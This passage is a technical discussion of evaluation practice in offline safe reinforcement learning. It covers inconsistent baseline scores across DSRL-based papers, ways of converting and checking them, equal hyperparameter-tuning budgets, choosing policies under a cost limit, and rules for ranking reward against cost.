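A simulator with larger hazards is an unlikely cause, because it should have changed every method's cost, and the costs of COptiDICE and BEAR-Lag hardly changed. Dividing CDT's costs by the wrong limit would have multiplied all of them by the same factor, but the ratio between the two sets of costs ranges from 0.92 on PointGoal1 to 2.23 on CarButton2. The CDT policies probably behaved differently.

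The two methods that changed most, CDT and BC-All, both learn by imitation. They may share a difference in training, though two methods are too few to establish that. Someone with the code and the saved policies could test several explanations:

- **Target rewards.** The table of main settings in the DSRL paper doesn't include the target rewards for CDT, and the paper refers readers to the code repository for settings specific to one algorithm. Running one saved policy with both groups' targets would show their effect without any retraining. CDT's average reward on the navigation tasks is 0.45 in both tables, which counts slightly against this explanation, because a more ambitious target should normally change the reward too.
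- **Checkpoints.** Liu and colleagues tested the last policy that training produced. A group that tested an earlier policy, or picked the best of several, could get a different cost. Testing a series of saved policies from one run would show how much the cost varies late in training.
- **Library versions.** A researcher can send the same list of actions to two versions of the simulator, from the same starting layout, and compare the costs step by step. Any difference must come from the simulator or the libraries beneath it.
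- **Changes to the CDT code.** Training with an old and a new revision of OSRL, on the same data and with the same seeds, would show whether a later edit changed the results.

### Converting scores between limits

A third set of scores could help settle which of two tables is right, but it may use different cost limits. For example, Zheng and colleagues tested their baselines at a limit of 10 in Safety-Gymnasium and 5 elsewhere. If a policy ignores the limit, as BC-All does, a researcher can convert its scores by recovering the raw cost return.

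At a single limit, the cost return is the normalised cost times the limit. DSRL's average over three limits is equivalent to using a single limit of 34.3 in Safety-Gymnasium and 17.1 in the other two suites, so multiplying the published average by that number gives the cost return. On AntCircle, a Bullet-Safety-Gym task, the DSRL paper reports an average of 4.90 for BC-All, which is a cost return of 4.90 × 17.1 = 84. Zheng and colleagues report 19.45 at a limit of 5, which is a cost return of 97. The normalised costs differ by a factor of four, but the cost returns differ by about 15%.

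| BC-All's cost return | Liu and colleagues | Chemingui and colleagues | Zheng and colleagues | Highest recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntCircle | 84 | 80 | 97 | 200 |
| CarButton2 | 43 | 47 | 45 | 300 |
| HalfCheetahVelocity | 449 | 180 | 179 | 250 |
| SwimmerVelocity | 162 | 90 | 30 | 200 |
| Average of 9 MetaDrive tasks | 35 | 19 | 16 | 50 to 85 by task |

The three papers roughly agree on AntCircle and CarButton2. On HalfCheetahVelocity, where a simulated robot runs under a speed limit, two papers agree almost exactly and the DSRL paper is the outlier. Its value of 449 is well above 250, the highest cost return that Liu and colleagues list for any trajectory in that dataset. A policy cloned from the whole dataset should have a cost near the average recorded cost. Its cost can be higher if its errors take it into unfamiliar states, but a cost above every recorded one should be checked.

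The published standard deviation for this score is 8.3, or about 285 after conversion, so a few extreme runs could have raised the average. An error in the table could also have raised it, and only the results of the individual runs would show which happened. HalfCheetahVelocity has a large effect on the suite's average. BC-All's average cost over all 21 Safety-Gymnasium tasks is 3.03 in the DSRL paper and 2.56 in the CAPS paper. Without HalfCheetahVelocity, the averages are 2.52 and 2.43.

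The three values for SwimmerVelocity are all far apart, so none is a clear outlier. This makes the task a poor choice for checking a new installation against published results. In MetaDrive, the average from the DSRL paper is about twice the other two.

Rounding can't explain these gaps. The tables give two decimal places, so the recovered cost returns are accurate to within about 0.2 in Safety-Gymnasium and 0.1 in the other suites.

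The same arithmetic can convert Zheng and colleagues' normalised costs to DSRL's scale. Their limits are half of DSRL's lowest in every suite, so the costs are multiplied by 0.29. FISOR, which also ignores the limit, has a normalised cost of 0.83 on CarGoal1 at a limit of 10. Under DSRL's limits, the same policy's normalised cost would average 0.24. Its normalised reward would stay the same, because the limit affects neither its behaviour nor the reward scale.

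### Methods that respond to the limit

This conversion fails for CDT, BC-Safe and any other method whose behaviour depends on the limit. Each method's published average combines three different cost returns, and the average alone is not enough to recover them or to determine how the method would behave at a limit of 10.

It can still provide a rough check. Suppose that lowering the limit never raises CDT's cost. Its cost returns at limits of 20, 40 and 80 are then all at least as high as its cost return at 10. The average normalised cost is therefore at least 0.02917 times the cost return at 10, so dividing the published average by 0.02917 gives the highest cost return that CDT should have at a limit of 10. Zheng and colleagues tested CDT at that limit on six of the navigation tasks:

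| Task | Highest expected, from Liu and colleagues | Highest expected, from Chemingui and colleagues | Reported at a limit of 10 by Zheng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| CarButton1 | 55 | 93 | 71 |
| CarButton2 | 54 | 121 | 129 |
| CarGoal1 | 41 | 40 | 32 |
| CarGoal2 | 43 | 74 | 61 |
| CarPush1 | 14 | 28 | 21 |
| CarPush2 | 45 | 64 | 46 |

The costs at a limit of 10 are too high to be consistent with the DSRL scores on five of the six tasks, though only just on CarPush2. They are too high for the CAPS paper's scores only on CarButton2, and by a small margin. They therefore fit the CAPS paper's scores better, which suggests that CDT's navigation costs in the 2024 DSRL table are too low.

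The evidence isn't conclusive. Zheng and colleagues found that lowering the limit sometimes raised the cost of methods with an average-cost constraint, which would break the assumption behind the check. They may also have used different target rewards. But a researcher who copies CDT's navigation scores from the DSRL table should know that two later sets of results suggest higher costs.

### Means and spreads from different tests

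In *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance*, Keswani, Kumar and colleagues introduce FOCAL, which divides states into feasible and infeasible ones, as FISOR does, but generates each action in a single step. In November 2026, they reported that FOCAL kept within limits of 10 and 5 on all 26 tasks they tested. Their results table also gives means and standard deviations for seven baselines.

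Zheng and colleagues had tested six of these baselines on 24 of the tasks. All 288 mean rewards and costs for those baselines and tasks are identical to two decimal places in the two tables. New training runs would not agree so closely, so the means almost certainly come from the earlier results. Reusing published scores is common, and both sets of results use the same limits. The means for HopperVelocity and Walker2dVelocity must have another source, because Zheng and colleagues' table doesn't include those tasks.

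The main table that Zheng and colleagues published has no standard deviations. For the five baselines that also appear in the DSRL paper, about 255 of the 260 standard deviations in the FOCAL table match the ones that Liu and colleagues published in 2024. Those describe tests at DSRL's three higher limits:

| Cost on one task | Zheng and colleagues | Liu and colleagues | Keswani and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
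| CPQ on CarButton1 | 40.06 | 9.66 ± 5.71 | 40.06 ± 5.71 |
| CDT on CarButton2 | 12.87 | 1.58 ± 0.02 | 12.87 ± 0.02 |
| BCQ-Lag on HalfCheetahVelocity | 57.06 | 18.21 ± 8.29 | 57.06 ± 8.29 |

Each mean is paired with a standard deviation from a different experiment. The tables don't show how this happened, and another paper may have combined them first. The caption of the FOCAL table describes the standard deviation as the spread across three training runs. For CDT on CarButton2, that would mean runs with a cost return of about 129 had a standard deviation of only 0.2.

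The DSRL paper describes 0.02 as the standard deviation over 180 episodes, which cover three cost limits and many random layouts. The normalised costs of single episodes could hardly vary so little, so the figure probably measures something narrower, such as the spread between averages. It is equally unclear what the figure measures in papers that copy it.

The plain cloning column also has mismatched means and standard deviations. Keswani and colleagues describe this baseline as imitating the entire dataset, and its means match Zheng and colleagues' scores for such a policy. But its standard deviations match those of BC-Safe, which imitates only the safe trajectories. On HalfCheetahVelocity, the table therefore lists a cost of 17.93 ± 0.63. The DSRL standard deviation for cloning the whole dataset is 8.3, or about 28 when converted to a limit of 10. A reader would take the cost of 17.93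 to be precise, although the only published spread for that policy is larger than the cost itself.

FOCAL's safety results don't depend on these standard deviations, because the benchmark uses the mean to determine safety. But readers can't use the table to tell whether a difference between FOCAL and one of the five older baselines is larger than chance would produce.

Converting the scores can also help check columns with no obvious source. According to the scores in its own paper, LSPC's reward-maximising version has a cost return of about 10.3 on DroneCircle, so its normalised cost under a limit of 5 would be 2.06, but Keswani and colleagues report 0.00 for LSPC there. LSPC also has a cautious version, and the two papers may have tested different policies under the same name, so a results table should say which version was used.

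### Faulty code that many papers share

Rerunning every baseline avoids mismatched numbers, but the results still depend on the quality of the code. In online safe RL, for example, Safety Gym's CPO implementation underperforms. In the 2023 preprint of the DSRL paper, Liu and colleagues write that many papers using such implementations inadvertently reported poor results. Because CPO was a standard baseline, a weak implementation made every method compared with it look better.

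Liu and colleagues give no figures for the size of this effect, and the 2024 version of their paper leaves the passage out. They credit their better safety performance to both refining the code and choosing suitable settings, so their remark doesn't separate programming errors from poor tuning.

OSRL could spread errors in the same way, because many researchers rely on it for baselines. Shared code makes results more consistent, but two papers can also agree because they contain the same error. CPQ's average Safety-Gymnasium cost is 2.79 in the DSRL paper and 2.88 in the CAPS paper. If both groups used the same CPQ code, this agreement shows that the result is repeatable, but not that the code follows the original algorithm.

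Tests with a known answer can catch some of these errors:

- At a limit of 40, every recorded CarRun trajectory is safe. BC-Safe and BC-All then train on the same data, and with the same seed and settings they should produce the same policy.
- With an extremely high limit, the cost penalty in BCQ-Lag should stay at zero, so the method should behave like ordinary BCQ.
- After each step, the remaining allowance in CDT's input should fall by exactly the cost of that step.
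- Suppose a log has one three-step episode with costs of 0, 1 and 1, and ends in a fall. With a discount factor of 0.99, a cost critic trained on it should estimate 0.99 + 0.98 = 1.97 for the first step.

These tests take minutes and need no published scores. They can't show that a method is well tuned, but they can find a wrong sign, a missing cost or a filter that removes the wrong trajectories.

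### Reproducing a baseline

Before comparing a baseline with a new method, the researcher should reproduce one of the baseline's published scores. BC-All on AntCircle is a good first test of the installation because it trains quickly and three papers report its cost return as between 80 and 97. The next test should use the baseline that matters most to the comparison.

The researcher must first match the published settings, even if they plan to change them later. For DSRL's 2024 results, Liu and colleagues used seeds 0, 10 and 20, and tested the final policy. They trained for 100,000 gradient steps in Bullet-Safety-Gym and 200,000 in Safety-Gymnasium. The batch size was 2,048 for CDT and 512 for the other methods. The cost limits and the versions of the dataset, the simulator and OSRL must also match. If an old version no longer runs, the researcher should report the substitute.

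An exact match is unlikely, so the researcher should decide in advance how large a gap to accept. As a rough guide, the normalised costs in the two published sets of BEAR-Lag scores differ by 0.16 on average and by 0.37 at most across the 16 navigation tasks. CDT's differ by 0.78 on average, which is too much to attribute to chance without investigating.

The researcher should then save the raw reward return and cost return of every test episode, together with the task, method, cost limit, training seed and episode length. DSRL's usual design produces 6,840 rows per method across all 38 tasks, which fit in a small text file. Anyone can use this file to calculate scores at each limit, check an average or work out a standard deviation. If such a file existed for the 2024 DSRL results, a reader could see whether a few extreme runs caused BC-All's cost of 449 on HalfCheetahVelocity.

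The released code should include the exact revision, the configuration files, the rule for choosing a checkpoint and, for CDT, the target rewards. Training logs also help, because they show whether a bad score comes from one failed run or from all of them. Saved policies let other researchers rerun the test without retraining, which makes it much easier to tell a change in the simulator from a change in the learning code.

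Copying some baseline scores is reasonable because rerunning every baseline can take a lot of compute. The table should mark each copied score and name its source, and the caption should give the original cost limits and number of episodes. A mean and its standard deviation must come from the same experiment. If the researcher converts a score to another cost limit, the table should also give the original value. The table should report scores that depend on the cost limit only at the limits where they were measured.

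If a rerun still disagrees with the published score after these checks, the paper should report both. A claim of improvement over the baseline is best supported when it holds against the better score. For example, a new method with an average Safety-Gymnasium cost of 1.3 would look safer than CDT when compared with the rerun's 1.66, but less safe when compared with the original 1.06.

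## Tuning every method on equal terms

Even when the code is correct, researchers have to choose its hyperparameters, which are settings such as the learning rate or the strength of the penalty on cost. They usually do this by training many policies, running each one in the simulator and keeping the settings that worked best.

Tuning in the simulator departs from the offline setting, where the reason to learn from a log is to avoid letting half-trained cars drive among hazards. Suppose a researcher tries five values for each of two settings, with three training seeds per combination and 20 test episodes per policy. The search trains 75 policies and runs 1,500 episodes. If the policies have an average cost return of 40, the cars spend 60,000 steps inside hazards before the final test begins. In a simulator, this uses only computing time, but a company with real cars would have to skip the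 search or accept the accidents. In ordinary offline RL, a bad trial policy may only waste time, but under a safety constraint it can cause the harm that the constraint is meant to prevent.

### How DSRL and FISOR chose their settings

Liu and colleagues tuned the DSRL baselines in three steps and ran policies in the simulator to judge the results:

1. They started from the defaults in Tianshou, a general RL library, and removed the cost limit. They then adjusted common settings, such as the learning rate, batch size and network size, until the agent could complete the task. Most of the base algorithms needed only a few trials.
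2. They set a cost limit of 40 and ran a grid search over the safety settings, such as the penalty coefficient in the Lagrangian methods. They kept the combination with the best overall performance.
3. They ran another grid search over settings specific to one algorithm, such as the number of attention heads in CDT's transformer.

Testing only the final policy of each training run prevents a hidden form of tuning. A researcher who tests a policy every 20,000 steps of a 200,000-step run and reports the best one gets ten chances at a good score instead of one.

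Liu and colleagues explain that they used the simulator to measure the best performance each algorithm can reach, and that tuning without it is still an open research problem. This is a reasonable aim, but the result depends on how long the search lasts, and they don't report the number of trials for any method. "Best overall performance" also doesn't specify how much extra reward could make up for extra cost.

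The limit of 40 may have favoured some results over others. It is the middle test limit in Safety-Gymnasium but the loosest in Bullet-Safety-Gym and MetaDrive. A penalty that works at 40 may be too weak at 10, and the resulting violations would count against the algorithm. The mismatch grows as the limit gets stricter. *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* uses a limit of 5, so a baseline that kept DSRL's settings would have a penalty tuned for a limit eight times as high. Researchers who change the limits should therefore repeat the second step for every baseline.

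Zheng and colleagues used the same FISOR settings on all 26 of their tasks. They tried different values for two settings, the number of candidate actions and the optimism of the value estimates. Both mainly changed how cautious the policy was and had little effect on whether it was safe. The published sweep is for CarPush1, one of the 26 test tasks, so the choice of settings still used some information from the simulator. But the settings weren't tuned separately for each task, which makes good results on all 26 more convincing.

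Zheng and colleagues chose one other setting from the data alone. DSRL records only costs, so FISOR needs a number for how bad an unsafe state is. They found that training worked best when the average predicted violation was near zero, and set the number to 25 on that basis. Anyone can check this average during training without running the policy.

DSRL also uses the same CDT settings on every task, so the two approaches overlap. Neither paper provides a way to see how the ranking would change with more or less tuning.

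### Performance at different budgets

Kurenkov and Kolesnikov (2022), in *Showing Your Offline Reinforcement Learning Work*, introduced the online evaluation budget to make this visible. They count the budget as the number of policies that a user can afford to run before choosing one. If a researcher has trained N policies and sorted their returns from V₁ (lowest) to V_N (highest), the expected best return among b randomly chosen policies is

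Σ Vᵢ [(i/N)ᵇ − ((i − 1)/N)ᵇ]

The term in square brackets is the probability that policy i is the best of the b draws. The formula in the paper has an extra factor of 1/N, which must be a misprint because these probabilities already add up to 1. Without it, the formula gives 20 for one draw, 24.4 for two and 26.7 for three when three policies have returns of 10, 20 and 30. A researcher can calculate the whole curve from one round of tuning, with no further training.

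Kurenkov and Kolesnikov applied this to published results for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. There is no cost limit in this task, and the numbers are reward returns:

| Method | Settings tried | Budget of 1 | Budget of 3 | Budget of 15 | Full budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 3 | 1,794 | 2,179 | – | 2,179 |
| CQL | 30 | 1,773 | 2,072 | 2,603 | 2,832 |
| PLAS | 15 | 1,475 | 1,996 | 2,507 | 2,507 |
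| BCQ | 12 | 1,325 | 1,742 | – | 2,062 |

A user who can run only three policies does better with plain cloning than with CQL, which gives unfamiliar actions low value estimates. A conventional table would hide this because it would show only the last column, where CQL is well ahead. CQL's lead over PLAS, another method that stays close to recorded actions, is 325 at full budget but 96 when both have 15 tries. Most of the published lead therefore comes from CQL's longer search.

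This calculation treats each policy's return as known once someone has run the policy. In practice, a few episodes give only a rough estimate, and the random layouts in the car task make it rougher.

### The Clean Slate protocol

*A Clean Slate for Offline RL* (Jackson, Berdica and colleagues, 2025) counts individual episodes instead. It distinguishes between training one policy and deploying it directly, choosing among several policies before or after deployment, and continuing to train on new data. Many papers claim to study offline RL in general, but they tune in the simulator, which means they choose among policies before deployment, and they don't state the budget.

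They also define a method as an algorithm together with a fixed range for each hyperparameter. The range has to be the same for every dataset, because a researcher who picks new ranges for each task is in effect proposing a new method each time. Their protocol then works as follows:

1. Draw settings at random from the fixed ranges and train one policy with each. Jackson and colleagues trained 20 policies per method and dataset.
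2. Run every policy for a large number of episodes and save the return of each episode.
3. Pick eight of the 20 policies at random, to represent the candidates that a user might have.
4. Simulate the user's search with a bandit algorithm. At each turn it chooses a policy and draws one of that policy's saved returns. It favours policies with a high average so far, plus a bonus for those it has rarely tried.
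5. After each turn, note which policy has the highest estimated return and look up its true average.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 many times (500 in their experiments) and plot the average result against the number of episodes used.

The many episodes in step 2 are only for measurement. The simulated user sees only the returns the bandit draws, so the left end of the curve shows what someone with few trials could expect, and the right end approaches the score in a conventional table.

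Jackson and colleagues tested ten existing methods on nine D4RL datasets, and none did well on all of them. ReBRAC, which combines value estimates with a penalty for departing from recorded actions, was best at at least one budget on five datasets, and IQL was best on four. On the datasets outside robot locomotion, three methods that learn a model of the environment never ranked above sixth and did not beat behaviour cloning at any budget. Their original papers had tested them only on locomotion, so their hyperparameter ranges probably suit those tasks.

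Some curves dipped, meaning a few more episodes led to a worse choice. On one Hopper dataset, a group of ReBRAC policies had lower average returns than the best policies but higher maximum returns. When the bandit first tried each candidate once, a lucky episode from one of these "distractor policies" could rank that policy first, and this became more likely as the bandit tried more candidates.

The protocol doesn't remove all hidden tuning. Jackson and colleagues took the ranges from each method's original paper, and many of those ranges came from experiments on similar tasks. A researcher can also choose a narrow range around settings that already worked in the simulator. Researchers should therefore fix a new method's range before running the method on the test tasks, and explain in the paper where the range came from.

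### How much tuning changes a ranking

The largest study of this problem is *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (Omi, Bae and colleagues, September 2026). They trained 162,864 policies with ten methods on 114 datasets, using nearly a million GPU-hours. They generally tried about 200 combinations of settings for each method on each dataset.

They compared their tuned policies with the original code, run with the published settings or the closest available ones. On the 49 datasets they could compare, tuning raised scores substantially and changed how the methods ranked. IQL overtook BCQ on both summary scores. Behaviour cloning, which is often near the bottom of published rankings, moved to around the middle in tasks with continuous actions.

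In those tasks, most of the improvement came within the first 25 to 50 trials. The ranking took longer to settle, because the search may find good settings early for one method and late for another. Omi and colleagues also found that scores varied more between settings than between random seeds in 92% of the combinations of method and dataset. If a baseline is poorly tuned, running it with ten seeds only measures its weak performance more precisely. Among the best quarter of settings, however, the two kinds of variation were similar, so seeds matter again once the search has found a good region.

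None of the ten methods has a cost limit. They are BC, a version of BC that copies only a selected percentage of trajectories, BCQ, CQL, the decision transformer, IQL, ReBRAC and three imitation methods from robotics. The rankings and the figure of 25 to 50 trials are therefore not direct evidence about safe RL. But several safe methods, such as BCQ-Lag, CDT and CAPS, build on these learners. If BCQ's settings are poor, BCQ-Lag starts from a weak learner, and a paper may wrongly attribute BCQ-Lag's poor result to the fine.

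Safe methods also have more to tune. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (Brahmanage and Kumar, 2026) describes Lagrangian methods such as BCQ-Lag as difficult to tune. The paper's own method, BCRL, gives the policy a running safety budget and rules out actions whose lowest achievable future cost exceeds it, so it has no penalty weight to adjust. If that makes tuning easier, BCRL should have its largest advantage at small tuning budgets, but a conventional results table can't show this.

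The trial count in *JumpStart* also leaves out the steps that agents spend inside hazards during tuning. Omi and colleagues tested each policy for 100 episodes, so 25 to 50 trials require 2,500 to 5,000 episodes. With an average cost return of 20, that would be 50,000 to 100,000 steps inside hazards for one method on one task.

They did find a way to avoid some of these trials. For each of six methods, they took the best 10% of trials from other environments and used the median value of each numerical setting. On 25 held-out environments, the average score (leaving out the highest and lowest quarters) rose from 0.47 with a library's defaults to 0.70 with these borrowed settings. Full tuning reached 0.93, so the borrowed settings gave about half the gain of full tuning without any trials on the new task.

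A DSRL researcher could do the same by tuning on some tasks and testing on others. The researcher would discard the trials that exceeded the cost limit, then choose the one with the highest reward from the rest. Nobody knows yet whether the chosen settings would also keep costs within the limits on new tasks.

### Choosing a policy under a cost limit

The Clean Slate protocol ranks policies by reward alone, so it must be extended for safe RL. The natural extension is to choose the policy with the highest estimated reward among those whose estimated cost is within the limit.

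Suppose the limit is 20 and a researcher has four policies:

| Policy | Normalised reward | True average cost return |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 12 |
| B | 0.50 | 18 |
| C | 0.60 | 26 |
| D | 0.70 | 34 |

B is the right choice. To keep the example simple, assume that the researcher knows the rewards exactly, that the cost of a single episode has a standard deviation of 20, and that average costs follow a normal distribution. The outcome then depends on the number of trial episodes:

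| Episodes per policy | Chooses B | Chooses A | Chooses C or D (unsafe) | No policy passes | Total cost of the trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 41% | 24% | 30% | 5% | 450 |
| 20 | 61% | 29% | 9% | 1% | 1,800 |
| 100 | 84% | 16% | 0.1% | 0% | 9,000 |

With five episodes each, the researcher chooses an unsafe policy 30% of the time. The unsafe policies earn more reward than B, so any of them that looks safe by luck ranks above B. Reducing the risk to 0.1% takes 400 episodes and 9,000 steps inside hazards.

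A longer search makes it more likely that an unsafe policy passes by chance. If eight policies all have a true cost of 26, the chance that at least one appears safe is 90% with five episodes each and 53% with 20. A researcher who reports the cost from those same episodes would then report an unsafe policy as safe, and the method with the most trials would benefit most. The final test therefore has to use new episodes.

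One remedy is a safety margin. If the researcher runs 20 episodes per policy and requires the estimated cost to be at least one standard error below the limit, the chance of an unsafe choice falls from 9% to 1%. But the chance of choosing B also falls, from 61% to 29%, and 15% of the time no policy passes.

A margin doesn't help against rare disasters. A car that avoids every hazard in 19 episodes out of 20, but gets stuck in a hazard for 600 steps in the other, has an average cost of 30. Five trial episodes have a 77% chance of showing no cost, and since all five results are then identical, the estimated standard error is also zero. It takes 59 episodes to have a 95% chance of seeing the problem at least once. The car's policy is the counterpart of a distractor policy, with a misleadingly low cost instead of a misleadingly high reward.

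The extended protocol would save both the reward return and the cost return of every episode. In each simulated search, it would apply the rule above and fall back on the policy with the lowest estimated cost if none passes. The researcher would then plot three results against the budget: the average reward of the chosen policy, the share of searches that end with an unsafe policy, and the total cost of the trials. The bandit also needs to change, because the one Jackson and colleagues use returns most often to policies with high rewards. In this example, it would run many of its episodes with D, the most dangerous car.

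Research on bandits covers the underlying problem of using a fixed number of trials to find the best option that meets a constraint. *Fixed-Budget Constrained Best Arm Identification in Grouped Bandits* (2026) presents an algorithm whose probability of error matches the theoretical minimum up to constants. *Asymptotically Optimal Linear Best Feasible Arm Identification with Fixed Budget* (2025) proves a similar result for problems in which the options share a linear structure. Both aim for the right final choice, but neither result shows how to keep the trials safe. Applying either algorithm to offline safe RL policies would be a further extension.

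### Equal budgets in practice

Equal treatment means giving every method the same number of trained policies and trial episodes, and the same rule for choosing the winner. Some methods also use the simulator during training. In *Don't Trade Off Safety*, the agent may run a limited number of episodes to check whether its current policy is safe, and the result determines whether it next optimizes reward, cost or both. It may also use new episodes to correct its critic. All of these episodes count toward the method's episode budget.

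Simple baselines need tuning too. For BC-Safe, the researcher can vary the cost below which a trajectory counts as safe. This is easy to try and could make BC-Safe considerably stronger at tight cost limits.

For a method that needs retraining for each limit, the full protocol takes 2,280 training runs (20 policies for each of the 38 DSRL tasks at each of three limits), compared with 342 in DSRL's usual design. A limit-conditioned method takes 760. A researcher without enough compute could run the protocol on a few tasks and use the settings chosen there for the rest. Giving the baselines more tuning than the new method is also acceptable, since it makes a win for the new method stronger evidence.

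### Choosing without a simulator

A researcher who has only logged data must estimate each policy's reward and cost from it, commonly with fitted Q evaluation. This method trains a network in the same way as a cost critic, except that the policy stays fixed. The policy's estimated cost is the network's average estimate over the recorded starting states, using the actions the policy would take there. A second network estimates reward in the same way, and the researcher applies the selection rule to the two estimates.

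Omi and colleagues report that an earlier study by Paine and colleagues, covering 2,560 policies, found that fitted Q evaluation could often rank policies without new episodes. Applying a cost limit also requires accurate estimates of each policy's cost. Suppose the estimates for the four policies above are all 25% too low, at 9, 13.5, 19.5 and 25.5. The ranking is still correct, but C now appears to be within the limit of 20, so the rule chooses it.

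Several things can cause such errors:

- The policy may take actions that are missing from the data, so policies that differ most from the recorded drivers are the hardest to judge.
- The estimate is discounted, but DSRL's limit is not. If a car spends 20 steps inside hazards, spread evenly over 1,000 steps, its discounted cost with γ = 0.99 is only about 2.
- The recorded starting states may be easier than average, as DSRL's density filter could make them.
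- The evaluation network has hyperparameters of its own, and the researcher can't check them against the simulator either.

Reusing the critic from training would make matters worse, because the policy has already learned to choose actions that the critic scores as safe. Kurenkov and Kolesnikov set aside some trajectories for validation before training begins, and these can be used to train a separate evaluation network. They also found that the best technique for choosing policies offline depends on the budget, and that choosing at random could be competitive when the budget is small. If a few real episodes are possible, a sensible compromise is to use fitted Q evaluation to discard the policies that look most dangerous and use the episodes to test the rest.

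### Intervals for actions the data don't support

*Which Comparisons Can a Clinical Offline RL Benchmark Support?* (Alif, Mustari and Afrin, November 2026) proposed reporting an interval instead of a single estimate, because a single estimate hides how much of it is guesswork. The paper studied ICU-Sepsis, a simulated treatment task built from hospital records, in which a policy's value is the probability that the patient survives. The task has 713 patient states and 25 possible treatments, but the records contain enough examples for only 2,238 combinations of the two, so the benchmark uses made-up results for the other 15,587.

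By default, ICU-Sepsis assumes that a rarely used treatment has the average effect of the well-documented treatments for the patient's state. Its software also has an option to assume that the patient dies instead. When a policy picks treatments at random, 78% of patients survive under the first assumption, about the same as under the doctors' policy, and 1% survive under the second.

Alif and colleagues prove that the assumption of death gives a lower bound on a policy's value. The averaging assumption gives an upper bound if rarely used treatments have no hidden benefit. Given the documented results, one policy is certain to beat another if its lower bound is above the other's upper bound. Among pairs where at least one policy uses poorly documented treatments, this test settles 46.3% of comparisons. Without the assumption of no hidden benefit, the upper bounds rise and the share drops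 to 6.6%.

On a sepsis simulator with known dynamics, none of the approach's 152,237 certified comparisons was wrong when it used the true results for the documented treatments. A real benchmark has to estimate those results from records. When they were estimated from simulated records, 10.6% of the certified comparisons were wrong. Statistical bounds that also covered this estimation error were too wide to settle any comparison.

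They recommend reporting both ends of the interval for every policy, along with the probability that the policy uses a poorly documented treatment. Comparisons that assume no hidden benefit should appear separately, with the amount of hidden benefit that would overturn them. Estimation error needs its own bound.

The same idea extends to a cost limit. Suppose a car has an average cost of 10 before it first takes an unsupported action. It takes such an action in 5% of episodes, with 500 steps left on average. In the best case, the remaining steps add no cost and the average stays at 10. In the worst case, every remaining step is inside a hazard, which adds 0.05 × 500 = 25 and brings the average to 35. The car is therefore safe at a limit of 40 and unsafe at a limit of 5, but at a limit of 20 the data don't show whether it is safe. A benchmark could report such a policy as undecided instead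 of calling it safe or unsafe.

Applying this to DSRL would require a definition of support. With 25 treatments, a researcher can easily count how often doctors used each one. The car's two controls are continuous, so almost no action occurs twice, and the researcher has to decide how close a recorded action must be to count. A looser definition gives narrower intervals, so the researcher should choose the definition before looking at the results.

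## Scoring reward and cost on one task

After the final test, every method has a reward and a cost on each task, and the researcher needs a rule for comparing them. The rule matters a great deal. In the DSRL results that Liu and colleagues published in 2024, the seven baselines scored as follows on CarGoal1:

| Method | Reward | Cost | Place under the usual rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| BCQ-Lag | 0.47 | 0.78 | 1 |
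| BC-All | 0.39 | 0.33 | 2 |
| COptiDICE | 0.35 | 0.54 | 3 |
| BC-Safe | 0.24 | 0.28 | 4 |
| CPQ | 0.79 | 1.42 | Unsafe |
| CDT | 0.66 | 1.21 | Unsafe |
| BEAR-Lag | 0.61 | 1.13 | Unsafe |

The scores are out of date as a ranking. In February 2026, Bai and colleagues reported a reward of 0.61 at a cost of 0.99 for RCDT on the same task. But the row is still a useful example because it is short enough to work through by hand, and BC-All, BC-Safe or even CPQ would be first under other reasonable scoring rules.

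### The safety-first rule

The usual rule is to discard every method with a normalised cost above 1 and rank the rest by reward. This follows directly from the objective, which is to maximise reward while keeping cost within the limit. A policy that exceeds the limit isn't a solution, however high its reward. With this rule, researchers also don't have to decide how much reward a hazard step is worth.

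Liu and colleagues rank safety first and reward second in their evaluation criteria. Among safe methods, Bai and colleagues treat lower cost as secondary, arguing that an overly cautious policy can reduce its cost without making more progress on the task. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), a suite of simulated tasks for online safe RL, counts a "win" for the method with the highest reward among those with an average cost under 25.

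A method can win under this rule without being able to control its cost. In the *CRAX* results, PPO, which ignores cost, wins one of the eight tasks at the easiest level and another at the middle level. On those two tasks, its ordinary behaviour happened to stay within the limit.

The rule can also give very different results to methods with nearly equal costs if one is just below 1 and the other just above. In the CarGoal1 results of Bai and colleagues, RCDT has a reward of 0.61 and a cost of 0.99, and CDT has 0.59 and 1.01, so RCDT takes first place and CDT counts as unsafe. If their cost returns differ by the same amount at each of DSRL's three limits, the 0.02 difference in cost is about 0.7 hazard steps in a 1,000-step episode. Liu and colleagues require a cost below 1, while other papers accept exactly 1.

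Once a method's cost is below the limit, reducing it further does not improve the score. In the same table, FISOR has a reward of 0.49 and a cost of 0.12, which is 80% of RCDT's reward and an eighth of its cost. If extra safety below the limit has no value, RCDT deserves its lead. But an operator may well give up some reward for a wider safety margin, because a measured cost is only an estimate and a real car will meet conditions that the simulator lacks.

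Once a method exceeds the cost limit, the size of the violation makes no difference. On BallRun, all seven of the 2024 baselines were unsafe, with costs from 1.16 (CDT) to 5.08 (BC-All). Under the rule, they all tie and no method wins. RCDT and several other methods have since passed this task, but the same problem occurs on any task where every method is still unsafe. A simple fix is to rank the unsafe methods by cost, below all the safe ones.

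The cliff is harder to repair, but a researcher can show whether it affects the result by moving the pass mark. With the 2024 scores, BCQ-Lag stays first for any pass mark from 0.78 up to 1.13, so its lead over the other six doesn't depend on the exact position of the line. In the newer comparison, lowering the pass mark from 1 to 0.98 puts FISOR first instead of RCDT. (This is only a check on the scores. A policy trained for a different limit might behave differently.)

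### Pareto efficiency

One way to avoid a pass mark is to look for the Pareto-efficient methods. A method is Pareto-efficient if no other method has at least as much reward and at most as much cost, while being strictly better on at least one of them. On CarGoal1, COptiDICE is not Pareto-efficient because BC-All has more reward (0.39 against 0.35) and less cost (0.33 against 0.54). The other methods are all Pareto-efficient.

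Six of the seven methods are therefore Pareto-efficient, and the criterion doesn't rank them. It also doesn't account for the cost limit. CPQ is Pareto-efficient because it has the highest reward, although its cost is 42% over the limit.

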